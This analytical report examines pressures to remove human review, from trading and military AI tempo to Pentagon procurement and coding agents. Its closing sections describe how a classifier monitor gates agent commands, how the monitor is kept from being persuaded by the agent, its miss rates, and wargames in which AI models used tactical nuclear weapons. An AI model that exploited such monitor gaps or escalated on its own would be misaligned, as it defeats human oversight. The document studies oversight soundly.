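According to *Minimalist Market Design*, major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, although some markets have tried related ideas. Exchanges have a financial interest in speed because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. It is also unclear how much slower a market should be. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), which analyses one-second batches on the Ethereum blockchain, cites work by Albert Menkveld and Marius Zoican on what happens when an exchange speeds up. Market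 makers can correct their old quotes sooner, but fewer ordinary orders reach those quotes before snipers, who trade against outdated prices. In their model, a faster exchange raises trading costs only when news arrives often relative to ordinary traders, so the best speed varies from market to market.

### The military case for tempo

Two armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can make both of them wait. The military argument for speed is that commanders should follow Boyd's advice to get inside the enemy's decision loop, and that machines can now do this better than people. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, traces part of the appeal of military AI to the hope of operating at "machine speed", a phrase that Robert Work used in 2015 as US deputy secretary of defence. A later Pentagon memo shortened the argument to "speed wins".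 Commanders who accept this argument expect that if they wait for approval while the enemy's machines fire, they will be the slow player, with a payoff of 1.

RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) describes DASH 2, a US Air Force exercise in which software produced recommendations 16 times faster than people did. Programs from just two companies generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or about 300 for each. No commander could study 300 plans in the time saved, so the software also ranked them according to the commander's intent and the changing situation. A commander who chooses from the top of that list depends on how accurately the software accounts for both. These figures measure how quickly software can produce plans, not whether the plans would work against an enemy.

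### Flash war

Speed may also endanger the side that has it. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article and talk, examined this danger in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that a country fighting at machine speed may lose sooner as well as win sooner.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, uses the term "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). The name refers to the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. A flash war could start between two navies whose robot boats patrol the same strait. One boat might swerve to avoid debris, and a boat on the other side might classify the swerve as an attack and fire. The first navy's boats would return fire, and nearby drones would join in. By the time either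 government heard about it, its forces would have been fighting for several minutes. This could happen even if every machine worked as designed, because each navy can test its boats only against guesses about the enemy's secret software. Nobody could halt the battle for both sides, the way an exchange can suspend trading after a crash.

Fear of such a defeat could also speed up nuclear decisions. Horowitz argues that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war very quickly may prepare to launch nuclear missiles as soon as they receive a warning, or give local commanders permission to launch in advance. Robot boats and drones would then reduce the time to review a nuclear launch, even if humans still made every launch decision.

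The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, explored the danger in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance China, the strongest power in the region, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and they used the settings to signal resolve. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation.

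Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The fighting in the game killed people, and the players' attitudes changed sharply after the first deaths. The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody much cared. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

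That is a reason to take flash war seriously, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is. People played the game, so the machines' reactions must have depended on the rules and on the staff who ran it. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis, which could cause escalation at any speed. To separate the effect of speed from that of misread signals, researchers would have to replay the same crisis with slower machines. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios.

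### Replies and later wargames

In his 2026 article, Horowitz also takes seriously the reasons countries might not speed up. Political leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have good reason not to hand it to software. Armed forces also want reliable weapons, and a system that might start a war by accident isn't reliable. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that speeds up nuclear decisions alone bears much of the risk itself.

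Horowitz also argues that a faster machine can give people more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten minutes to detect and confirm the launch, which leaves 20 minutes for a decision. If software cuts the ten minutes to two, leaders have 28. They can use the extra time to question the warning, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when his computers reported an American attack that wasn't happening. This benefit depends on leaders using the saved time to deliberate instead of planning to respond sooner, and on the software being reliable. Developers have no large collection of real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system, so they must use simulated ones, which can make the system brittle, or prone to fail on unusual cases that the training did not cover.

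Horowitz argues that how much risk a nuclear state will take depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait and still retaliate. In the stag hunt, this raises the payoff for staying slow against a fast rival. If that payoff rises from 1 to above 2, staying slow becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Horowitz presents this as theory and acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle whether AI makes nuclear war more likely.

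Some recent wargames use AI models as players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis and set their own aims. The models avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used such weapons in the conflict only when the researchers ordered that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. By contrast, Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations.

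League and Dawson ran each of their three versions only a few times. Their models could also invent moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson can't tell which difference between the studies mattered. None of the versions tested the effect of speed. If their explanation is right, though, the danger of a flash war would depend heavily on what commanders had told their machines to achieve, and slowing the machines down would not address that part of the problem.

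A tabletop game about uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Pacific produced a different argument against matching a rival. Two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, ran the game. Breaking Defense reports that the participants concluded the United States should take the lead on safety rules to prevent collisions, even if China did not agree to them. But a country gives up much less by following collision rules than by holding fire in a battle, so the result may not extend to weapons already in combat.

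### What a speed advantage rests on

A faster loop lets a side make more moves, which helps only if enough of them are right. Suppose each right move gains one unit and each wrong move loses one. A side that makes n moves an hour and gets a fraction q of them right gains n(2q − 1) units an hour. A careful side that makes six moves an hour and gets 80% right gains 3.6. A fast side that makes 60 moves gains 12 if it gets 60% right, but loses 6 if it gets 45% right.

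This simple model favours speed when mistakes do little harm. The fast side beats the careful one as long as it gets slightly more than 53% of its moves right. But suppose a wrong move loses ten units because it kills civilians or brings another country into the war. A side must then be right about 91% of the time to break even, and below that level every additional move worsens its position on average.

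In these terms, Johnson criticizes the race for tempo for increasing n while neglecting q. He calls the pursuit of ever-shorter cycles, which Boyd named "rapid looping", short-sighted and says its benefits probably won't last. More data and quicker processing don't improve orientation, where a commander works out what the enemy wants and when to stop.

In a passage that Johnson quotes, Boyd wrote that the quick cycles at the bottom of an organisation have to fit inside the slower cycles at the top, or the whole loses its cohesion. A missile crew may need to act in seconds, while the government needs days to decide whether to widen a war. If the crew's decisions commit the government before it has made up its mind, the army as a whole has lost control of what it is doing. Johnson therefore doubts that confining AI to small tactical decisions would contain its effects.

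He also describes mission command, a way for armies to act faster while keeping people in charge. Senior officers set the aim and let their subordinates decide how to achieve it, so fewer decisions have to go through headquarters. This relies on trust and a shared outlook, which take a long time to build.

Johnson's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how much haste harms decisions. A system that interpreted events well could also raise n and q together, though a human commander would still need time to check it.

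In many operations, the decision takes up little of the total time. Horowitz gives the example of hunting mobile missile launchers, which can drive away while an attacker finds them, passes their positions to its forces and gets weapons to the target. If the search takes five minutes, the decision two and the missile's flight 20, removing the decision and all human review would shorten the operation by only 7%.

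The evidence that speed gives a decisive advantage is strongest in trading. Aquilina and colleagues define latency arbitrage as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that capturing it is mainly a contest of speed. Programmers have decided in advance how the system should interpret market data, a mistake usually costs a few pounds, and the first order to arrive takes the whole profit. Defence against incoming missiles and some cyberattacks may be similar. The evidence is much weaker for military campaigns and nuclear crises, where the enemy's intentions are unclear and one mistake can outweigh many successes. An army could learn more by running the same exercise with several time limits for human review and comparing who wins and how many mistakes each side makes.

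## How buyers and investors make speed a requirement

Commanders who want to act faster than an enemy need machines that allow it, and somebody has to order, pay for and approve them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, secretary of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed orders to turn the armed forces into an "AI-first" organisation (Department of War, 2026). His six-page strategy is the source of the slogan "speed wins". In it, Hegseth also wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

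Hegseth did not define "alignment." AI researchers use the word to mean that a system pursues the aims its makers intended, while managers use it to mean agreement between departments. He could therefore be accepting some risk that the machines will do the wrong thing, or some risk that his own offices will get in each other's way. Either way, he is telling officials to accept that risk rather than move too slowly.

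### From a slogan to a contract

The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects" and puts the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in charge of measuring them. The office has to report "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" to the deputy secretary each month. It also ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact.

Cycle time is how long one full pass through a process takes, and a manager can shorten it in good or bad ways. For example, a software update might take ten days to write, five to test and five to approve. If a manager drops the tests, the cycle falls from 20 days to 15 and the improvement appears in the next monthly report, but any faults appear later, perhaps in someone else's report.

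Contracts reward speed too. Hegseth told the office to arrange with suppliers for the newest AI models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A supplier that needs 60 days to adapt a model to military networks is at a disadvantage, even if it spends the extra month looking for faults. The rule doesn't require commanders to switch models, and the public will have used each one for up to a month by the time it is deployable. But public use is unlikely to show how a model behaves when it helps to plan an air strike.

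Tests are among the "blockers" that Hegseth wants to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, security approval, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Three days after signing the strategy, Hegseth spoke at SpaceX's Texas headquarters. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he said such barriers now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Officials who insist on a test may therefore have to show that it doesn't put troops at risk.

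Other provisions tie money to adoption. An AI system's future funding will depend largely on figures for how much people use it and what it does for their missions. Military exercises that make no real use of AI face a budget review. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must also allow "any lawful use", which stops suppliers from imposing their own limits, presumably including a rule that a person must approve every strike.

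Most of this concerns fielding speed, as the table shows.

| Provision of the January strategy | What it speeds up | Kind of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models deployable within 30 days | Buying and installing software | Fielding |
| Monthly "deployment velocity" figures | Installing software | Fielding |
| Barrier Removal Board | Testing, security approval and contracting | Fielding |
| User feedback "within days not years" | Correcting and updating software | Fielding |
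| "Open Arsenal" project | Turning intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons | Fielding |
| "Agent Network" project | Battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike | Operating |
| Monthly "operational cycle-time" figures | Not defined: either military operations or a project's own development | Either |

The strategy neither sets a minimum time for human review nor orders commanders to abolish it. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that Hegseth left the department's earlier expectations of human control in place without mentioning them or its ethical principles for AI. Commanders may interpret that omission differently. If "operational cycle-time" means the time from spotting a target to striking it, commanders who shorten human review will show better results in the monthly report.

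### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other security bodies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Agencies must make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", and they had 120 days to revise their buying rules so that their staff no longer use older models than the public does. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to adoption first.

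NSPM-11 also provides for much of what a supervisor needs. It requires testing, plans a dedicated test range, and prioritizes research on controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Suppliers must not be able to alter a system without the government's knowledge, which protects operators from unexpected changes in how familiar software behaves. The same clause prevents a supplier from switching off a system that the supplier considers dangerous.

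The civil-liberties group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The timetable gives some grounds for a similar complaint about testing. Agencies had 120 days both to speed up their purchases and to submit standard test methods for review, so the faster buying could begin before anyone had settled the methods. Both the test range and the research depend on funding from Congress.

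### Fewer people to do the testing

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and survive attack. In May 2025, seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he said redundant work in the office was affecting the department's ability "to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter". The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

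The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. Each post therefore covered about 3.0 programmes before the cuts and 3.8 in January. It would have covered 5.9 if the list of programmes had stayed the same. These averages are rough because the posts include administrative staff, but the office seems to have kept the workload per post from doubling by overseeing fewer programmes.

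The remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They think weapons with undocumented shortcomings are now more likely to reach troops. This is a prediction by people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and examples of faulty weapons would make it more persuasive. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The armed services still have their own test teams, but those teams work for the same services that want the weapons.

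Staff also worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid tests. Only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the testing office's list in February 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which cites GAO. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by May the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected its work. Warren and her co-signatories add that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

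### What waiting costs

Defenders of faster procurement reply that delay also kills people. A soldier who waits years for a defence against drones is in danger the whole time, and test reports do not measure that danger. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a Department of War press release that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

The best evidence for this argument comes from GAO, the auditor that criticised the testing cuts. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time for major programmes to deliver a capability rose to more than 12 years. *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), also from GAO, says that weapons buying has wasted billions of dollars and decades of time.

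Whether a test is worth the wait depends on the system. If a hypothetical drone-warning system would save two lives a month, delaying it three months for a test would lose six. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has a fault that would kill 40 people before anyone understood it, and that the test would certainly find the fault. The test would then save four lives on average, fewer than the six lost to the delay. If the fault would kill 100 people, the test would save ten lives on average and be worth the delay. In his sentence about imperfect alignment, Hegseth decides this comparison in advance for every system the department buys, from office chatbots to battle management.

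It is also unclear how much of the 12 years testing accounts for. GAO mainly blames programmes that start before their technology is ready. Of 40 programmes that entered the middle-tier route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies, although the route is supposed to take no more than five years. The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster* attributes delays to Congress routinely passing the defence budget after the financial year has begun, which holds up contracts. Waiving tests would not recover the time lost to either problem.

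In December 2025, GAO recommended saving time in a different way, by involving testers from the start, testing repeatedly and continually asking users for feedback. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Warren complains in the letter that the department had acted on none of them by August 2026.

### What venture capital needs

Some of the pressure for speed may come from the suppliers' investors. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, Schwarz (2025) argues that venture capital needs very rapid growth to make its usual profits, and that it has been reshaping defence to allow that growth.

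A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, wealthy people and others, buys stakes in young companies and aims to sell them within about ten years. Most of the companies fail or disappoint. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns. At that rate, a fund aiming to triple its money after putting $1 million into each of 100 companies needs $180 million of its $300 million to come from six of them. Those six must return, on average, 30 times what the fund put in.

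Young companies raise new money every 12 to 18 months and have to show growth each time. Pentagon contracts often took 18 to 24 months to finalise, so a company could reach its next round of fundraising without having sold anything. Investors couldn't count on a takeover either, because a sale to one of the big defence contractors usually returned one or two times the investment, compared with 10 or 15 times for other kinds of software. They therefore needed companies that could grow large enough to go public, which required the Pentagon to buy more, and sooner. The investor Reid Hoffman uses the term "blitzscaling" for the general approach of putting speed ahead of efficiency when the future is uncertain.

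An investor in this position may have nothing against oversight. A rule that delays a contract by a year hurts the fund whether it protects civilians or only creates paperwork.

The theory explains why investors would want faster procurement. According to Schwarz, American venture investment in defence start-ups rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022, while officials talked more and more about speed. This correlation does not show that investors brought about faster procurement, because the war in Ukraine, fear of China and rapid progress in commercial software could have caused both trends.

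The most convincing evidence of influence concerns contracts. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for awarding rocket launches without competition, and dropped the case when the Air Force agreed to take bids. In 2016 the data company Palantir sued the Army for shutting it out of an intelligence system. The judge ruled for Palantir, which later won the $823 million contract. Palantir told investors in 2020 that its victory was transforming procurement across the federal government. Companies have reason to boast to investors, but given the order of events, the lawsuit very likely helped Palantir win the contract.

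Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff helped to build the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, which buys from start-ups. They wrote that no chief executive hoping to book revenue before the next fundraising could wait two years for a contract, and so "we needed a new way". By their own account, they shortened a government process to suit investors' schedules. But the government had invited this influence, because the defence secretary, Ash Carter, had set up the office to get the start-ups' technology.

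Other items on Schwarz's list show that companies and investors sought influence and had access to officials, but are weaker evidence that they changed policy. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023, and venture capital firms employ more than 50 former Pentagon officials. Thirteen companies and funds signed an open letter asking the defence secretary for reforms. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a government commission that recommended "more agile acquisition" while he held stakes in military start-ups. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence still, because a speaker may just be borrowing the host's slogan. In 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, told an event organised by Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", provided that nobody broke the law or the constitution.

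Complaints about slow procurement are older than the investment boom, which counts against the theory. The National Research Council criticised the Pentagon's way of buying software in 2010. Defense One notes that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models. Google, a public company for two decades, supplies AI to the Pentagon and can benefit from the 30-day rule as much as any start-up.

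Venture capital has probably helped to shorten contracts and open them to new bidders, but it is much less clear whether it has also weakened tests or human review. The closest evidence Schwarz offers is the use of "other transaction agreements", contracts that bypass the ordinary purchasing rules and carry less oversight. Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril have profited from them. A better test would compare similar programmes with and without venture-backed bidders, and check whether those with such bidders had shorter trials or gave operators less time to decide. The pressure Schwarz describes comes from fund managers and officials who may never have written code, which supports the view that incentives matter more here than the temperament of engineers.

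### How slow procurement caused accidents

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that the old, slow way of buying military software often wasn't safe. Most American military software has followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials write the requirements and a contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system, in that order. Operators usually get their say during the final tests, when changing the design would cost too much. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70–90% of the decisions that affected safety were made in the first stage, when planners settle the concept.

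Late feedback can cause accidents. Designers may build displays that people misread under pressure, or fail to learn how crews actually use a machine. Even when operators discover a fault, the contractor may be unable or unwilling to fix it so late. Ding sees this last pattern in the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, because trials had already revealed some of the problems.

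The case of the USS Vincennes shows how a bad display can mislead a crew. On 3 July 1988, the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The display did not show whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change mentally, on a scratch pad or on a calculator.

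Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had fought for such an indicator in the 1970s. He had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the equipment, and was one of the few people on the project who knew what it was like to use it in combat. He told Ding that the company sent its requirements to the Navy for review and got "one meeting of a few hours" in response. In 1988 the crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. They had to spend part of that time doing arithmetic because of how the display had been designed, after years of slow development.

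During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software kept time less accurately the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Closer contact with the crews would have corrected that assumption, and a quicker release might have saved the soldiers.

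These accidents have other possible explanations. The Vincennes investigators blamed human error under stress. In one reconstruction, Aegis had given the airliner's tracking number to another aircraft that was landing, so a crew member who looked up the number saw the wrong plane descending. This looks like what theorists call a "normal accident", one that a complex, fast-moving system will eventually produce through an unforeseen combination of events. Ding replies that designers who worked with operators could have foreseen the confusion and added an alert. He doesn't deny that training and complexity also mattered.

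In the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, by contrast, the US military and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The US Air Force assigned landing and take-off slots with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles of trial and user feedback. Kessel Run had replaced a Lockheed Martin project that began in 2006 and, ten years later, had still done little to involve users.

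The airlift eventually reached 2,627 flights, more than the tool could handle, which led to the 12-hour repair. Liaison officers, some of them on the ground, told the programmers what users needed, and the programmers tested each change on a copy of the system before applying it to the real one. They could run a test in hours, so they were able to shorten the cycle without skipping tests.

The airlift is limited evidence about safety. It shows a quick recovery from a breakdown, but nobody knows how the Lockheed Martin system would have coped. A planning error might have left an aircraft without fuel support and forced it to land in a country that wouldn't take its passengers. That would have been serious, but much easier to correct than a missile strike. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates suit nuclear command systems.

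The accidents have a different weakness as evidence. If nearly all military software of the period came from waterfall projects, nearly all software accidents would too, even if the method were no worse than any other. Comparing the methods would require accident rates for both, which the Pentagon may be able to collect now that it is moving systems such as Aegis to continuous development. The cases do show how waterfall development can produce an accident, and the testimony of engineers such as Jaffe makes it plausible that earlier feedback would have prevented some of these accidents.

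### How quickly operators learn

Hegseth's strategy adopts part of this lesson. He asks for AI tools to reach operators early, for their feedback "within days not years", and for designs whose parts a different company can replace. These requests are consistent with Ding's argument, but Ding also warns that the Pentagon usually promotes fast development in the name of efficiency and treats safety as an afterthought. The strategy's metrics support his warning, because they cover speed, usage and effect on the mission but not how many faults operators found or whether anyone repaired them.

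A rough formula shows why this matters. If a version of some software stays in use for L days, and its operators need f days to learn how it goes wrong, then they have that knowledge for a fraction

1 − f/L

of its working life. Say that reports of errors take six weeks to come back, as in the bank's case, so f is 42. With a new version every year, the operators understand the current one 88% of the time. With a new version every 60 days the figure falls to 30%, and with one every month it is zero. If feedback takes only three days, however, they understand a monthly version 90% of the time. The formula exaggerates the harm of frequent releases when successive versions are much alike, because operators carry over what they learned from the last one.

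Faster releases do little harm to oversight, and may help it, when mistakes come to light quickly and someone has time to correct them. They suit a flight planner, since a bad slot causes trouble the same day. With targeting software, an investigation into a wrong strike may take months, and some mistakes may never come to light. The department can learn about those errors in time only by provoking them in trials beforehand. The Barrier Removal Board can waive those trials, and a smaller testing office has fewer people to oversee them.

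Even operators who know a system's faults need time to act on that knowledge. The crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, and better development could have given them a clearer screen but not more time. A buyer who rewards shorter operational cycles takes away time that operators need to use good feedback. The department could reduce the risk by including in its monthly reports how long operators take to notice a fault that testers have planted and how often they notice it before the system acts.

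## How software teams and AI companies remove approval steps

Programmers have been cutting back human review without being ordered to. Their tools show permission prompts so often that many people look for ways to turn the prompts off, and the companies that make the tools now help them do it.

Coding agents are programs that use a language model to write software. They can also act on a computer by editing files, running commands and sending data elsewhere. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

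### From permission for everything to a summary afterwards

Suppose a programmer at the bank asks Claude Code to find out why the fraud software keeps blocking house deposits. Under the original default settings, the agent asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command, so the programmer can refuse anything that looks wrong.

Say the job takes the agent an hour and involves 30 requests. If the programmer spends 20 seconds reading each one, review adds ten minutes. But the programmer has other work and gets to each request five minutes late on average, so waiting adds another two and a half hours, which is nearly all of the delay.

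The wait for approval comes to look like a defect in the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes asking every time as a safe default, but says it means "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the requests also harm security, because frustrated users switch the protections off, write rules that permit too much, or approve commands they don't understand.

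Next, the programmer usually writes rules that let the agent run certain kinds of command without asking. A narrow rule, such as one that lets it tidy the layout of code, removes very little oversight. But a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" removes nearly all of it, because a script written in the Python programming language can delete files or send customers' data abroad without the programmer seeing it.

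Many people have made this trade. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for commands by June 2026, and most of these permissions were about as broad as the Python one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar permissions among OpenAI's staff, including a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another Codex with no restrictions.

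Categories can work better if someone chooses them carefully. An article in Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* recommends "fast paths" for routine, reversible actions and "slow paths", with approval, for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders. It argues that requiring approval for every step makes the system uselessly slow or leads teams to quietly bypass the controls. The article offers no measurements, but the settings files support its prediction that teams will bypass controls.

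Next, a machine takes over the approvals, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The agent may always read and search files, and it may edit files inside the project because the programmer can undo those edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the job, and it turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

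Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Users can now leave the agent running overnight and find a finished pull request in the morning, which is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main code. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks on them when necessary, though he still reviews work that affects other teams. Among business customers, users of auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may be because the busiest programmers adopted it first.

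A programmer who watches the agent work is on the loop and can interrupt it, but one who goes to bed while it runs is out of the loop for every command that takes effect before morning. The programmer still decides whether to accept the code, but the pull request may not show what else the agent deleted, copied or tried.

One team at OpenAI has made even that decision optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, used Codex to build an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code themselves. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, and other agents do most of the reviewing. The amount of code helps explain why. Three people each reading 400 lines an hour would need about 21 weeks of full-time work to read a million lines, which is nearly the whole five months.

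Lopopolo writes that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower setting. The team still spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code until it handed most of that work to agents. It could rely on later corrections partly because its users were a few hundred colleagues and some outside testers. If a bank's fraud software wrongly blocks a deposit on a house, the customer can lose the house even if the bank corrects the code within an hour.

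### What a 97% approval rate means

In its post on how it built auto mode, Anthropic said that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic infers from the high rate that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. The rate is 97% if 3% of requests are bad and a careful reviewer refuses exactly those, but it is also 97% if 20% are bad and a careless reviewer refuses only 15% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom can't explain that rate. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need review. The reviewer allows 713 and refuses seven, and only three of those refusals lead to a question to the user.

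Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single commands. People evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. But they may reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users approve.

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The 1,053 paid professional testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

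Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even early in a session.

These reviewers would also add little to the classifier. It missed 116 commands, and they caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

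Anthropic has an interest in this result, since an agent that interrupts less is easier to sell. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a programmer whose company's database is at risk might check more carefully. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

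The comparison is with typical reviewers, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. It also advises against relying on the classifier for high-stakes infrastructure.

The way people change with experience is better evidence that their trust is justified. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching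 and stepping in.

Some experienced users probably do supervise agents by interrupting them, but not every interruption is supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing information or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correcting. Longer turns are also harder to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

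Anthropic argues from this study that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because that would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Its later test with planted commands supports this argument, since the results suggest that required approvals would stop about one dangerous command in seven.

### Code review when output outgrows reviewers

If nobody reads an agent's commands, reviewing its code matters more. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. At one supplier of airline crew-planning software, AI now writes 22% of the production code. Bosch and colleagues also cite earlier work on what they call the validation burden, which arises because AI can produce code faster than people can review it.

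Lopopolo's team ran into this problem when human testing became its bottleneck. He doesn't report how long its reviews took before and after the change, but he says people can review most of the agents' clean-up changes in under a minute. That may be long enough to check a renamed function, but it isn't long enough to work out whether a change to the fraud software will treat house buyers fairly.

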